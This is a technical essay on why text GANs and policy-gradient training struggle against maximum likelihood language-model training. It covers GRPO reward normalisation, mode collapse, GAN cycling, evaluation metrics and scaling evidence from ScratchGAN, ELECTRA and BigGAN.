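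Developers of language models now often rescale rewards within a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The reward $R_i$ of each answer becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose that seven of eight answers score 0.001 and one scores 0.002. By the arithmetic in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the best answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. They would get the same advantages if the best answer had scored 1 and the others 0, so the small difference in scores still gives a full-size training signal.

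The division enlarges errors just as much. If the discriminator's scores vary by 0.001 for reasons unrelated to quality, the answer with the highest score in the group is there by chance, but it still gets 2.47. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the error in the gradient has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If the spread of the rewards falls tenfold, the bound rises a hundredfold.

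Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) are consistent with this. Leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, as reward model scores usually are. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where each answer was either right or wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is safer, because a group with nearly equal scores then gets only small updates. But if the discriminator rejects everything, all the scores in the batch are nearly equal and this protection disappears. LeakGAN's rank-based rewards have a similar weakness. Guo and colleagues valued them for keeping the reward's mean and variance the same in every batch, but when scores differ only by noise, the ranking is random.

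### Rare sentences barely move

Mode collapse has several causes, and one of them is present even when every score is correct. Under a policy gradient, the average update to an output's softmax score is its probability multiplied by its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive from this how the balance between two outputs $i$ and $j$ changes during training:

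$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j}=q_i A_i-q_j A_j$$

The next table applies this to the faulty generator of the toy language, supposing that it writes about hail once in ten million sentences.

| Sentence | Probability, $q$ | Advantage, $A$ | Policy gradient update, $qA$ | Maximum likelihood update, $p-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0.8 | −0.043 | −0.034 | −0.3 |
| It is snowing | 0.2 | +0.172 | +0.034 | +0.1 |
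| It is hailing | 0.0000001 | +0.572 | +0.00000006 | +0.2 |

Hail has by far the largest advantage, yet the score for snow rises about 600,000 times as fast. These are exact averages, so larger batches would not change this.

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that maximising expected reward must end in collapse, even among equally good outputs. That claim is too strong as stated. If all outputs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the formula gives no change, so only chance in the sampling could favour one of them. They also assume fixed rewards, whereas a GAN retrains its discriminator, which lowers the scores of overused sentences.

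The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the output's share of its group. On a grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, while the modified version covered them all. Dividing by the share resembles using the reward $p/q$, which turns a policy gradient into maximum likelihood training. It cannot help an output that is missing from the group, such as hail.

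### The best reply to a frozen discriminator

The discriminator is frozen while the generator updates, so its scores for the toy language stay at 0.385 for rain, 0.6 for snow and 1 for hail. A perfect generator, which writes the three sentences in their true proportions, would average 0.572. A generator that wrote only "It is hailing" would score 1. Metz and colleagues point out that the best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only its highest-scoring output, so every generator update is a partial collapse towards that output. In the toy case, the first cause of collapse hides this second one because the generator hardly ever writes the hail sentence. A generator that wrote all three sentences would move towards hail.

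Researchers have largely fixed this problem for images. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to discriminators that use a single boundary to separate all real pictures from all generated ones. A generator can fool such a discriminator by moving all its pictures just past the boundary. The paper's loss instead scores each generated picture relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real picture.

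In a test on pictures of three handwritten digits, which come in 1,000 combinations, a generator trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 combinations and one trained with the paired loss produced all 1,000. Both losses needed a penalty on the slope of the discriminator's scores for real and generated pictures. Training diverged when the penalty covered only real ones.

### How policy gradients lose variety

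Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It falls when training makes an already likely word more likely, and rises when training favours an unlikely word. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a policy gradient, the change in entropy depends mainly on whether the more likely words also have higher advantages. In a well-trained language model they often do, so entropy falls.

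The toy generator is an exception because its most common sentence has the lowest score, so the update increases variety. An ideal discriminator that retrained after every step would keep correcting overuse in this way, but real discriminators can give high scores to whatever the generator already does well. Lu and colleagues report that SeqGAN tends to produce short sentences, which are easier to learn and so score highly.

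Several techniques keep entropy from falling. One adjusts clipping, which many algorithms use to stop training from changing a word's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. Limiting decreases to 20 percent and increases to 28 percent lets the probabilities of rare words grow more, and this kept entropy stable in experiments by Petrenko and colleagues. They also found that rounding a model's outputs to a common 16-bit number format has the opposite effect, because increases then reach their limit too early.

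The theory behind this does not yet reliably predict what happens in real training runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured entropy changes and those predicted by a similar theory, possibly because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses other optimisers.

Another technique is to penalise the generator for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the solution when the penalty is $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a reference $\pi_0$, and $V(x)$ is the expected reward of output $x$:

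$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{V(x)/\tau}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output that the reference can produce keeps some probability, so total collapse is impossible, though that probability may be tiny. With $\tau=0.01$, if one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is 22,000 times what it was in the reference. A larger $\tau$ keeps more variety but holds the generator closer to the reference, including its gaps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found this trade-off, as variety kept declining without the penalty but accuracy on the training tasks was lower with it.

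### Chasing the other player's last move

Suppose the toy generator does collapse and writes only about hail. An ideal discriminator retrained on this output gives hail a score of 0.167 and the other two sentences 1. The generator's best reply is to switch entirely to one of those two, say rain. The next discriminator gives rain 0.333 and the others 1, so the generator has to switch again. The pair never settles, because each player always has a better reply to the other's last move.

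Metz and colleagues saw this with data that formed eight clusters in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. They then trained the generator against a prediction of how the discriminator would respond over its next 10 updates, a method they call unrolling. With unrolling, the generator covered all eight clusters. The method is harder to apply to text because it also needs gradients through the generated samples.

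Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced cycling to an example with two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data is the number 0. The generator has one weight, $\theta$, and always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator also has one weight, $\psi$, and gives any number $x$ the logit $\psi x$, so $\psi$ is the slope of its logits. The only solution is $\theta=\psi=0$. If both players follow their gradients in very small steps, then

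$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=s\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=-s\theta$$

where $s$ is the discriminator's score for the generator's output and is always positive. It follows that $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta^2+\psi^2)=2\theta s\psi-2\psi s\theta=0$$

The two weights therefore circle the solution at a fixed distance.

| $\theta$ | $\psi$ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The discriminator learns to score high numbers lower |
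| 0 | −1 | The generator is correct, but the slope pushes it below 0 |
| −1 | 0 | The discriminator learns to score low numbers lower |
| 0 | 1 | The generator is correct again, but the slope pushes it above 0 |

When the generator reaches the right answer, the slope is at its steepest, and nothing in the game pushes the slope back to zero. If both players update at once, steps of ordinary size move them farther from the solution. Near the solution, $s$ is about one half, so with a learning rate of 0.2 each update adds $0.1\psi$ to $\theta$ and subtracts $0.1\theta$ from $\psi$. The distance from the solution then grows by about 0.5 percent per step, or 64 percent in 100 steps.

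A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator adds the missing push toward the solution. With $\gamma=1$ and the same learning rate, the distance to the solution shrinks to less than a thousandth of its starting value in 100 steps. The penalty is zero at the solution, so it leaves the solution unchanged. Mescheder and colleagues proved that similar penalties make full-sized GANs converge too, if the generator can match the data exactly and training starts close enough to that point.

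The Dirac-GAN is a better model of image GANs than of text GANs. Mescheder and colleagues explain that its instability near the solution arises when the data lies on a lower-dimensional surface. Earlier work proved that training can converge locally without a penalty when the generator and the data cover the same outputs, as they do with a softmax. For text, the generator's larger jumps from one dominant output to another are probably a greater danger than instability near the solution.

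A KL penalty can also stabilise a game between two models. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) study a simulator trained against an adversary that concentrates the training data where the simulator is least accurate. They penalise the adversary for moving away from a fixed distribution, and argue that this gives the game a single stable solution and prevents cycling. Unlike the slope penalty, a KL penalty can move the solution, because it pulls the adversary towards the fixed distribution.

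Their convergence proof covers the average of each player's strategies over time, in a game that is convex for one player and concave for the other. Games between neural networks generally don't meet that condition. The proof also gives no assurance to a developer who deploys only the final model, because the average can be right when the final model is wrong. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, $\theta$ averages exactly 0 over each full circle, which is the right answer, but the generator is almost never at 0.

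### What does a discriminator learn?

A discriminator would be useful after training for judging other models' work if it had learned what makes text or pictures realistic, but not if it had memorised its training set. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* discusses a test of this on BigGAN, a large image GAN. The discriminator was more than 98 percent accurate on the photographs it had trained on, but only 50 to 55 percent on photographs it had never seen. BigGAN's developers called the lower accuracy no better than guessing and concluded that the discriminator had memorised its training set.

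The result is harder to interpret than that, because all the unseen pictures were real. A discriminator that recognised realism would accept nearly all of them, while one that accepted only memorised pictures would reject nearly all. This one accepted about half, which fits neither description. The post's author came to think that the discriminator's output is arbitrary for pictures unlike any in its training. The output could still carry some information if the discriminator accepts far fewer than half of generated pictures.

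Another participant in the discussion doubted that memorisation was the full explanation. BigGAN trained more stably on a much larger set of images, and it probably saw each image at most four or five times, which makes memorising individual images seem unlikely. The same participant had also tried sorting images by a discriminator's score. Fixing a programming error made the sorting work much better, but others found that the order still did not really match how realistic the images looked.

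Even a perfect discriminator would be a poor measure of realism, because its score $p/(p+q)$ depends on the generator it trained against. In the toy language, "It is raining" is the most common real sentence but has the lowest score, only because this generator overuses it. If a developer froze that discriminator and used it to score other generators, one that wrote only about hail would score highest. If GAN training succeeded completely, every sentence would score one half.

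High accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator will make a good judge. A better test would use human text it has never seen and output from generators it never trained against. If its frozen scores are also used as a reward to train a new model, the discriminator has to be retested as that model learns, because the model will move towards whatever the scores favour.

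## Did text GANs ever beat ordinary language-model training?

Most early text GAN papers reported beating ordinary maximum likelihood training. But they measured only the quality of individual texts, and when researchers also measured variety, maximum likelihood training did better than nearly every text GAN. The strongest case for text GANs is ScratchGAN, which de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained without maximum likelihood pretraining. It came close to an ordinary language model on some measures but fell far behind on another.

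### The early tests

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on an artificial language. They gave a recurrent network random weights, called it the oracle, and had it write 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. Each generator trained on these sequences and then wrote 100,000 of its own. Its score was

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]$$

where $p$ is the oracle's probability, and lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, maximum likelihood training 9.04 and scheduled sampling 8.99. LeakGAN later reached 7.04. Following Huszár's argument about human readers, Yu and colleagues treated the oracle as a stand-in for one.

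This score doesn't measure what the generator leaves out. In the toy language of rain, snow and hail, a perfect generator scores 1.03. The faulty generator that omits hail scores 0.80, and one that writes only "It is raining" scores 0.69, the lowest and therefore best possible score. A generator can beat the oracle's own sequences by repeating the oracle's most probable ones, so the oracle's score of 5.75 is not the upper limit on performance that Guo and colleagues took it to be.

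Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that the flaw affects any score $s(x)$ that rates one text at a time. If higher is better, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)]\le\max_x s(x)$$

and a generator reaches the maximum by writing only the top-scoring text. Human ratings have this flaw too.

For real text, Yu and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated sentence also occur in reference text, and BLEU-5 counts sequences of up to five words. They had no human translation to compare against, so they used their whole test set as the reference. A generator could therefore get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence.

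SeqGAN's Chinese poems had a BLEU-2 score of 0.739, compared with 0.667 for maximum likelihood training and 0.746 for real poems. Seventy experts also judged 20 poems from each source. They thought a human had written SeqGAN's poems 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the maximum likelihood model's poems and 60 percent for the real ones. Their judgments are better evidence than BLEU, but 20 poems are too few to show much about how varied a model's output is.

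LeakGAN's results are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues compared its BLEU scores on news, image captions and poems with those of other GANs, but not with those of maximum likelihood training. They also used a lower temperature for generating text than for training, which tends to raise quality but reduce variety.

### Quality and variety together

*Texygen* (2018), a software platform for comparing text generators, introduced a measure of repetition called Self-BLEU. It computes BLEU for each generated sentence, using the generator's other sentences as references, and averages the results. A generator that always writes the same sentence scores 1. In Texygen's comparison of six methods, maximum likelihood training had the lowest Self-BLEU-5, at 0.408, and LeakGAN the highest, at 0.780.

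Self-BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found large differences between the versions of the metric in use. The original code may have included each sentence in its own reference set, which would inflate the score.

Using two scores also leaves many comparisons undecided, because one model may write better sentences and the other more varied ones. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by using a temperature sweep, which means sampling from each model at many temperatures and plotting its quality against its variety as a curve. If one model has better quality at every level of variety, it is the better choice whatever balance a user wants.

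Tuning every published GAN was impractical, so they built one GAN that could turn the main techniques of SeqGAN, LeakGAN and MaskGAN on or off. They searched 300 combinations of settings for this GAN and only 50 for the maximum likelihood model. Their GAN did better than the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code, so it was a reasonable representative of the field.

On the oracle test (lower is better), the maximum likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74 and LeakGAN's 7.04. At temperature 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than both GANs and even the 5.75 that Guo and colleagues reported for real data. At 0.001 it got the best score of all, 4.58, by producing practically the same sequence every time. When Caccia and colleagues also measured variety, using the probability each model gave to unseen sequences, maximum likelihood training beat the GANs across the whole range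 of temperatures.

The results on news sentences were similar. The table includes TextGAN, which trains its generator to match the features that the discriminator extracts from real text.

| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

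TextGAN's Self-BLEU-5 of 0.96 means it wrote nearly the same thing every time. The maximum likelihood model beat LeakGAN on both scores. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied than the maximum likelihood model's at this temperature, so the table alone does not show which model was better. In the sweep, the maximum likelihood model could match SeqGAN's variety at higher temperatures and still have a better BLEU score. The maximum likelihood model also beat FM-GAN, which avoids policy gradients.

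Caccia and colleagues also found that the generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces entropy and needs no extra training. The drop in entropy could explain why GANs had looked better on tests of quality alone, though they left open whether adversarial training also did something more useful.

A temperature sweep is an imperfect test of variety because lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each word separately, which narrows the openings of sentences more than it should. Caccia and colleagues therefore also tried rejection sampling, which discards sentences to which the generator assigns low probability, and a form of beam search, which keeps the most probable of several partial sentences. Maximum likelihood training still did better than GAN training.

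"Language GANs Falling Short" also tested Guo and colleagues' suggestion that training at a higher temperature makes the output more varied. Among 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text, because the generators adapted to the higher temperature and became more repetitive when it was removed.

### Similar verdicts from other measures

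Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly suspected that luck explained some of the published successes, because GAN results depended heavily on the random starting weights and papers usually reported only the best run. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), they tried 100 combinations of settings for each model, then retrained each model seven times with its best settings and reported the average.

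Semeniuta and colleagues used the Fréchet distance as their main measure. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure compares the average and spread of these lists for real and generated sentences. To test it, they removed whole topics from a sample of real sentences. The Fréchet distance rose sharply, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss.

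They also used two scores based on language models. The forward score uses a model trained on real text to rate generated sentences, so it measures quality. The reverse score uses a model trained on generated sentences to rate real text, so it gets worse if the generator leaves out some of the variety in real text. The GAN in the next table is a version of SeqGAN with one reward per sentence and no Monte Carlo completion.

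| Measure | Language model | SeqGAN version |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| Forward score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| Reverse score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 |

This GAN's sentences were perhaps slightly better, though the gap in human ratings was smaller than the GAN's standard deviation of 0.22. Real sentences were rated 4.27. The GAN's reverse score was clearly worse, so any gain in quality came with a loss of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, but they also didn't find the language model convincingly better than this GAN. The GANs with the best Fréchet distances used the lowest learning rate after pretraining, which amounts to almost no adversarial training.

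Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, measured the probability that GANs assign to real text. Some GANs output only characters, not probabilities, so the team gave the generator a real prefix, had it choose the next character 2,000 times, and used each character's share of those choices as its probability. They reported the average of $-\log_2 q$, called bits per character, where $q$ is the probability of the real next character. Lower is better, and guessing at random among 26 letters and a space gives 4.75.

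SeqGAN scored 1.85 after maximum likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training (lower is better), and it kept getting worse as adversarial training continued. A GAN without pretraining scored 3.31. The best language models of the time scored 1.19, but most of the gap between SeqGAN and those models was already present after pretraining, so that part probably reflects a weaker network. The change from 1.85 to 1.99 is the fairer comparison because it compares the same generator before and after adversarial training. Tevet and colleagues acknowledged that their method always supplies a real prefix, so it cannot detect any improvement in exposure bias.

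### ScratchGAN

All these GANs either relied on pretraining or did badly without it. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried many ways to train one from scratch and found that three things mattered most: a reward for every word, large batches and a discriminator that cannot easily memorise its training data.

ScratchGAN's discriminator judges every prefix of a sentence. If it gives the prefix ending at word $t$ a probability $D_t$ of being real, the word's reward is $2D_t-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. As in MaskGAN, discounted rewards for later words count too:

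$$R_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}(2D_s-1)$$

On news sentences, the best discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.23, so the reward for a word two places later counted at only about 5 percent of its full value. Each word's training signal therefore came mainly from its own score, which largely avoids the credit assignment problem.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used batches of 512 or 768 sentences, which reduced the variance of the gradient. They restrained the discriminator by randomly switching off some of its inputs, penalising large weights and normalising the values inside the network. When they added the techniques one at a time, larger batches helped most, and restraining the discriminator also helped substantially. None of their 50 training runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

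"From scratch" here means that the generator never had maximum likelihood training. Both networks still used word vectors pretrained on other text. The generator's sentences had a Fréchet distance of 0.015 from real news sentences, compared with 0.084 for a similar SeqGAN version without pretraining. The generator also scored slightly better on this measure than an ordinary language model, on both news and Wikipedia sentences.

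That last result is weakened by the researchers' use of different measures to select the two models. They chose the ScratchGAN version with the best Fréchet distance on validation data, but the language model with the best perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. Each model then did better on the measure used to select it. On BLEU and Self-BLEU, ScratchGAN came closer to the language model than earlier GANs had, but didn't match it, and the forward and reverse scores suggested that the language model's sentences were more varied.

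ScratchGAN's sentences shared fewer long word sequences with the training set than the language model's did, so it did not get its results by copying. But many of its sentences were ungrammatical, such as one that began "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game".

The largest gap was in perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log q$ per word on real text that the model has not seen. A perplexity of 42 is equivalent to choosing among 42 equally likely words. The language model scored 42, ScratchGAN 154, and a random generator 5,725. ScratchGAN gave a typical real word a probability 3.7 times lower than the language model did, which compounds to a factor of about 190 billion over a 20-word sentence.

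### Why perplexity and sample quality can disagree

A model can have poor perplexity and still write good sentences. The faulty generator in the toy language writes about rain and snow, and mentions hail only once in ten million sentences. A reader would find every sentence natural. But one in five real sentences is about hail, and each one adds 16.1 to the total loss. The generator's perplexity per sentence is therefore 45, compared with 2.8 for a perfect generator.

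A model can also have good perplexity while writing mostly gibberish. Suppose a language model with a perplexity of 42 starts writing gibberish 99 times out of 100. It still gives each real sentence at least a hundredth of its former probability, so $-\log q$ rises by at most $\log 100=4.6$ per sentence. For a 20-word sentence, that is 0.23 per word, which raises perplexity only to about 53, still far better than ScratchGAN's.

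In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) cite Theis and colleagues for the point that likelihood and sample quality tend to be independent for complex data. They add that, at larger scales, likelihood does help predict how useful a model will be after further training.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues thought perplexity was unfair to ScratchGAN because maximum likelihood training minimises it directly, whereas a discriminator penalises unnatural sentences and so favours quality over variety. Their own results weaken this defence, since they found ScratchGAN's sentences less consistent from word to word than the language model's and only slightly more coherent overall.

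### Faults in the measures

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed the weakness of BLEU with a 5-gram model, which chooses each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 20.67 on BLEU-5 and 19.73 on Self-BLEU-5, close to real text's 20.73 on both, but its sentences made little sense. Caccia and colleagues found that their model consistently wrote good sentences only at temperatures where its BLEU-5 score was twice that of real text.

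The other measures have different faults. The Fréchet distance depends partly on sentence length and is not very sensitive to word order. The forward and reverse scores may favour language models, because language models compute them. Semeniuta and colleagues noted that a program that only recited its training set would score perfectly on every automatic measure they tested. But these faults differ enough that they are unlikely to explain why maximum likelihood training matched or beat the GANs on most of the measures.

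Researchers now face the same difficulties with diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine many words at once. Computing the exact probability that such a model assigns to a text is usually impractical, so researchers measure how predictable the model's output is to another language model, often GPT-2. They call this measure generative perplexity and usually report it alongside the variety of words within each text.

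Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order and produces the same text every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained 1.3-billion-parameter diffusion model. Its word variety was also higher than that of real text. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that, for any generator that chooses among a finite set of equal-length texts, another that uses at most three of those texts can match both scores exactly.

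Pynadath and colleagues recommend temperature sweeps for these models too, because they found that small changes in temperature could reverse the models' ranking. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) explains that sampling with 32-bit numbers had accidentally lowered the effective temperature of some diffusion models, which made their generative perplexity look better. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) shows why a sweep is useful, because its method beats a rival at low and moderate variety but not at high variety. However, these sweeps measure variety only within each text, so they could miss a model that writes the same few texts repeatedly.

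### Small networks and short texts

The comparisons of text GANs with maximum likelihood training used small recurrent networks. Nearly all of Semeniuta et al.'s generators had a single layer, and ScratchGAN's generator had at most two. Caccia et al. and de Masson d'Autume et al. both used a news collection with a vocabulary of about 5,700 words and no sentence longer than 50 words. These experiments cannot show how adversarial training would work with the much larger networks that came later, although *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) found that text GANs had still not matched the gains of image GANs.

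Short texts may also have put the GANs at a disadvantage. If exposure bias grows with length, a method designed to remove it would help little on single sentences.

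## Were GANs the wrong method for text, or were they dropped too early?

Text GANs may have failed because ordinary training already achieved what they were meant to achieve, because they were too hard to train, or because researchers dropped them before trying them with large networks. The second explanation best fits the experiments from 2016 to 2019. There is also a good theoretical argument that even a well-trained text GAN would have gained little. Image GANs worked at larger scale than most researchers expected, but that is only weak evidence that text GANs would have done the same.

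### Turning a discriminator into a better language model

The argument that GANs were unnecessary rests on a theorem. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, proved that whenever a discriminator can recognise a language model's output, a developer can build the discriminator into the model and get one that fits real text better. (NLP is natural language processing, and an earlier version had the title *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*.)

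Here the discriminator gives each sentence a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 that is high for text it classes as generated, the reverse of $D$. Its advantage is its average score on generated text minus its average score on real text:

$$a=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]$$

Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect detection gives 1. The new model lowers the probability of sentences with high scores:

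$$q'(x)=\frac{q(x)\,e^{-af(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x q(x)\,e^{-af(x)}$$

Its loss, the average of $-\log q'(x)$ over real sentences, is lower than the old model's by at least $a^2/2$. The proof is short.

1. Taking logarithms of the definition of $q'$ shows that the loss falls by $-a\,\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\log Z$.
2. Since $\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\mathbb{E}_q[f]-a$, this equals $a^2-(a\,\mathbb{E}_q[f]+\log Z)$.
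3. Two standard inequalities, $\log Z\le Z-1$ and $e^{-r}\le 1-r+r^2/2$, show that the bracket is at most $a^2/2$. That leaves an improvement of at least $a^2/2$.

Suppose the generator for the toy language writes about hail once in ten million sentences, and the discriminator has learned only to flag rain. The discriminator's advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

| Sentence | Real text, $p$ | Old model, $q$ | Score, $f$ | New model, $q'$ |
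|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.748 |
| It is snowing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.252 |
| It is hailing | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.00000013 |

The loss falls by 0.082, from 3.82 to 3.74, while the theorem guarantees a drop of at least 0.045. A discriminator that flagged everything except hail would have an advantage of 0.2, and one round with it would multiply the odds of hail by 1.22. After about 73 rounds, hail would make up 10 percent of the output. A policy gradient would barely change the probability of hail, whereas this method changes the probability of every sentence directly.

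For models that score a sentence by a weighted sum of fixed features, likelihood training and GAN training have the same solution. The derivative of the forward KL divergence with respect to each weight equals that feature's advantage as a discriminator. Likelihood training therefore stops when no feature distinguishes the model's output from real text. A GAN with the same features would stop at the same point if it converged.

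The method is impractical for whole sentences because $Z$ sums over every possible sentence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore have the discriminator judge only the next word after a real prefix, which reduces $Z$ to a sum over the vocabulary. By their bound, a model with a perplexity of 42 needs at most about 3,000 rounds to bring the discriminator's advantage below 0.05. They also trained a SeqGAN, and when they built its discriminator into its generator this way, the loss fell by at least as much as the theorem predicts.

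### Where the theorem applies

The model has to be flexible enough to absorb the discriminator. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a model of human ages that can only spread its probability evenly from 0 up to some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, because any lower maximum would give that person zero probability and make the loss infinite. The model then puts about 17 percent of people at 100 or older, which is easy to recognise as fake. A lower maximum would look more realistic.

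Likelihood and realism should differ most in small recurrent networks, which are less flexible than large language models. The text GANs of 2016 to 2019 used such small networks, so they had a better chance than they would have today, but nearly all of them still failed. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain their failure, but it suggests that adversarial training has less to offer as networks grow.

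Judging one word after a real prefix also can't detect exposure bias, because the model never has to continue its own mistakes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the result to discriminators that judge $k$ consecutive words written by the model. If one of these has an advantage of $\epsilon$, a somewhat larger recurrent network could contain both the model and the discriminator, and its loss per word would be lower by at least $\epsilon^2/4k$. A developer can therefore check for such a discriminator without building one, by enlarging the network slightly and training it again. If the loss per word falls by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no discriminator of the permitted size has an advantage of $\epsilon$ over the smaller model.

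For 20-word passages and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.000125 per word, a very small difference to measure. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The network's size grows moderately with $k$, but the bound on its computing time grows faster than exponentially.

Cao and Vempala also describe text that next-word models cannot learn to write, such as sentences that give a very large number and then its prime factors. A program could pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model writing from left to right has to factor the number, which they assume is infeasible. This doesn't help the case for text GANs, because their generators also wrote from left to right.

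Two methods with the same goal can still give different results in practice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues caution that likelihood does not always track how good samples look, and they don't claim it is the better objective everywhere. Their argument is stronger for text than for images because a language model's softmax gives the probability of each word directly, while likelihoods for large images take a lot of computation.

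### What adversarial training cost

If GAN training and maximum likelihood training have the same goal, a GAN that starts from a maximum likelihood model should not get worse. But Tevet and colleagues found that SeqGAN, which starts this way, got steadily worse at predicting real text. Its small network may have made the two goals differ somewhat, but noisy training is the simpler explanation.

A later experiment measured the harm from adversarial training more cleanly. *ELECTRA* (2020) pretrains networks that read text. A generator fills in blanks in real sentences, and a discriminator classifies each word as original or replaced. Developers keep only the discriminator after pretraining. The generator normally trains by maximum likelihood, but *ELECTRA* also tested training it by reinforcement learning to fool the discriminator. The adversarially trained generator restored the original word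 in 58 percent of blanks, compared with 65 percent after maximum likelihood training. It also put most of its probability on a single word for each blank, so its output had little variety.

This generator always saw real text around the blanks, so it had no exposure bias to correct. The discriminator judged every word, so the poor result did not come from giving a whole sentence a single score. The ELECTRA team mainly blamed reinforcement learning, which needs many samples when there are so many words to choose from. Their networks were transformers, like current language models, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens, so the problem was not confined to small recurrent networks. Measuring accuracy at restoring words favours maximum likelihood, which trains for exactly that, but this cannot explain the loss of variety.

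Reducing exposure bias could have made up for this disadvantage, but results from He and colleagues suggest that it would have helped little in short texts. Results from Arora and colleagues allow for a larger benefit in long texts, but credit assignment is also hardest there.

### Image GANs at larger scale

*GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, attributes the decline of image GANs to historical accident. By 2022, researchers commonly said that GANs were too unstable to train on very large datasets. Gwern argues that nobody had shown this and that the best evidence pointed the other way.

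That evidence comes from BigGAN. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, first trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Batches eight times as large gave much better pictures, but training collapsed after 732,000 steps. Making the network 50 percent wider improved the pictures further, but training collapsed sooner, after about 295,000 steps. A strong penalty on the slope of the discriminator's scores prevented collapse but lowered a standard measure of picture quality by 45 percent.

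The team then trained BigGAN on 292 million images, and it stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps. Wider networks also kept producing better pictures. Gwern thinks GANs become unstable when the dataset is small enough to memorise, which fits the signs of memorisation in BigGAN's discriminator. Brock and colleagues wrote only that larger datasets may partially relieve the instability.

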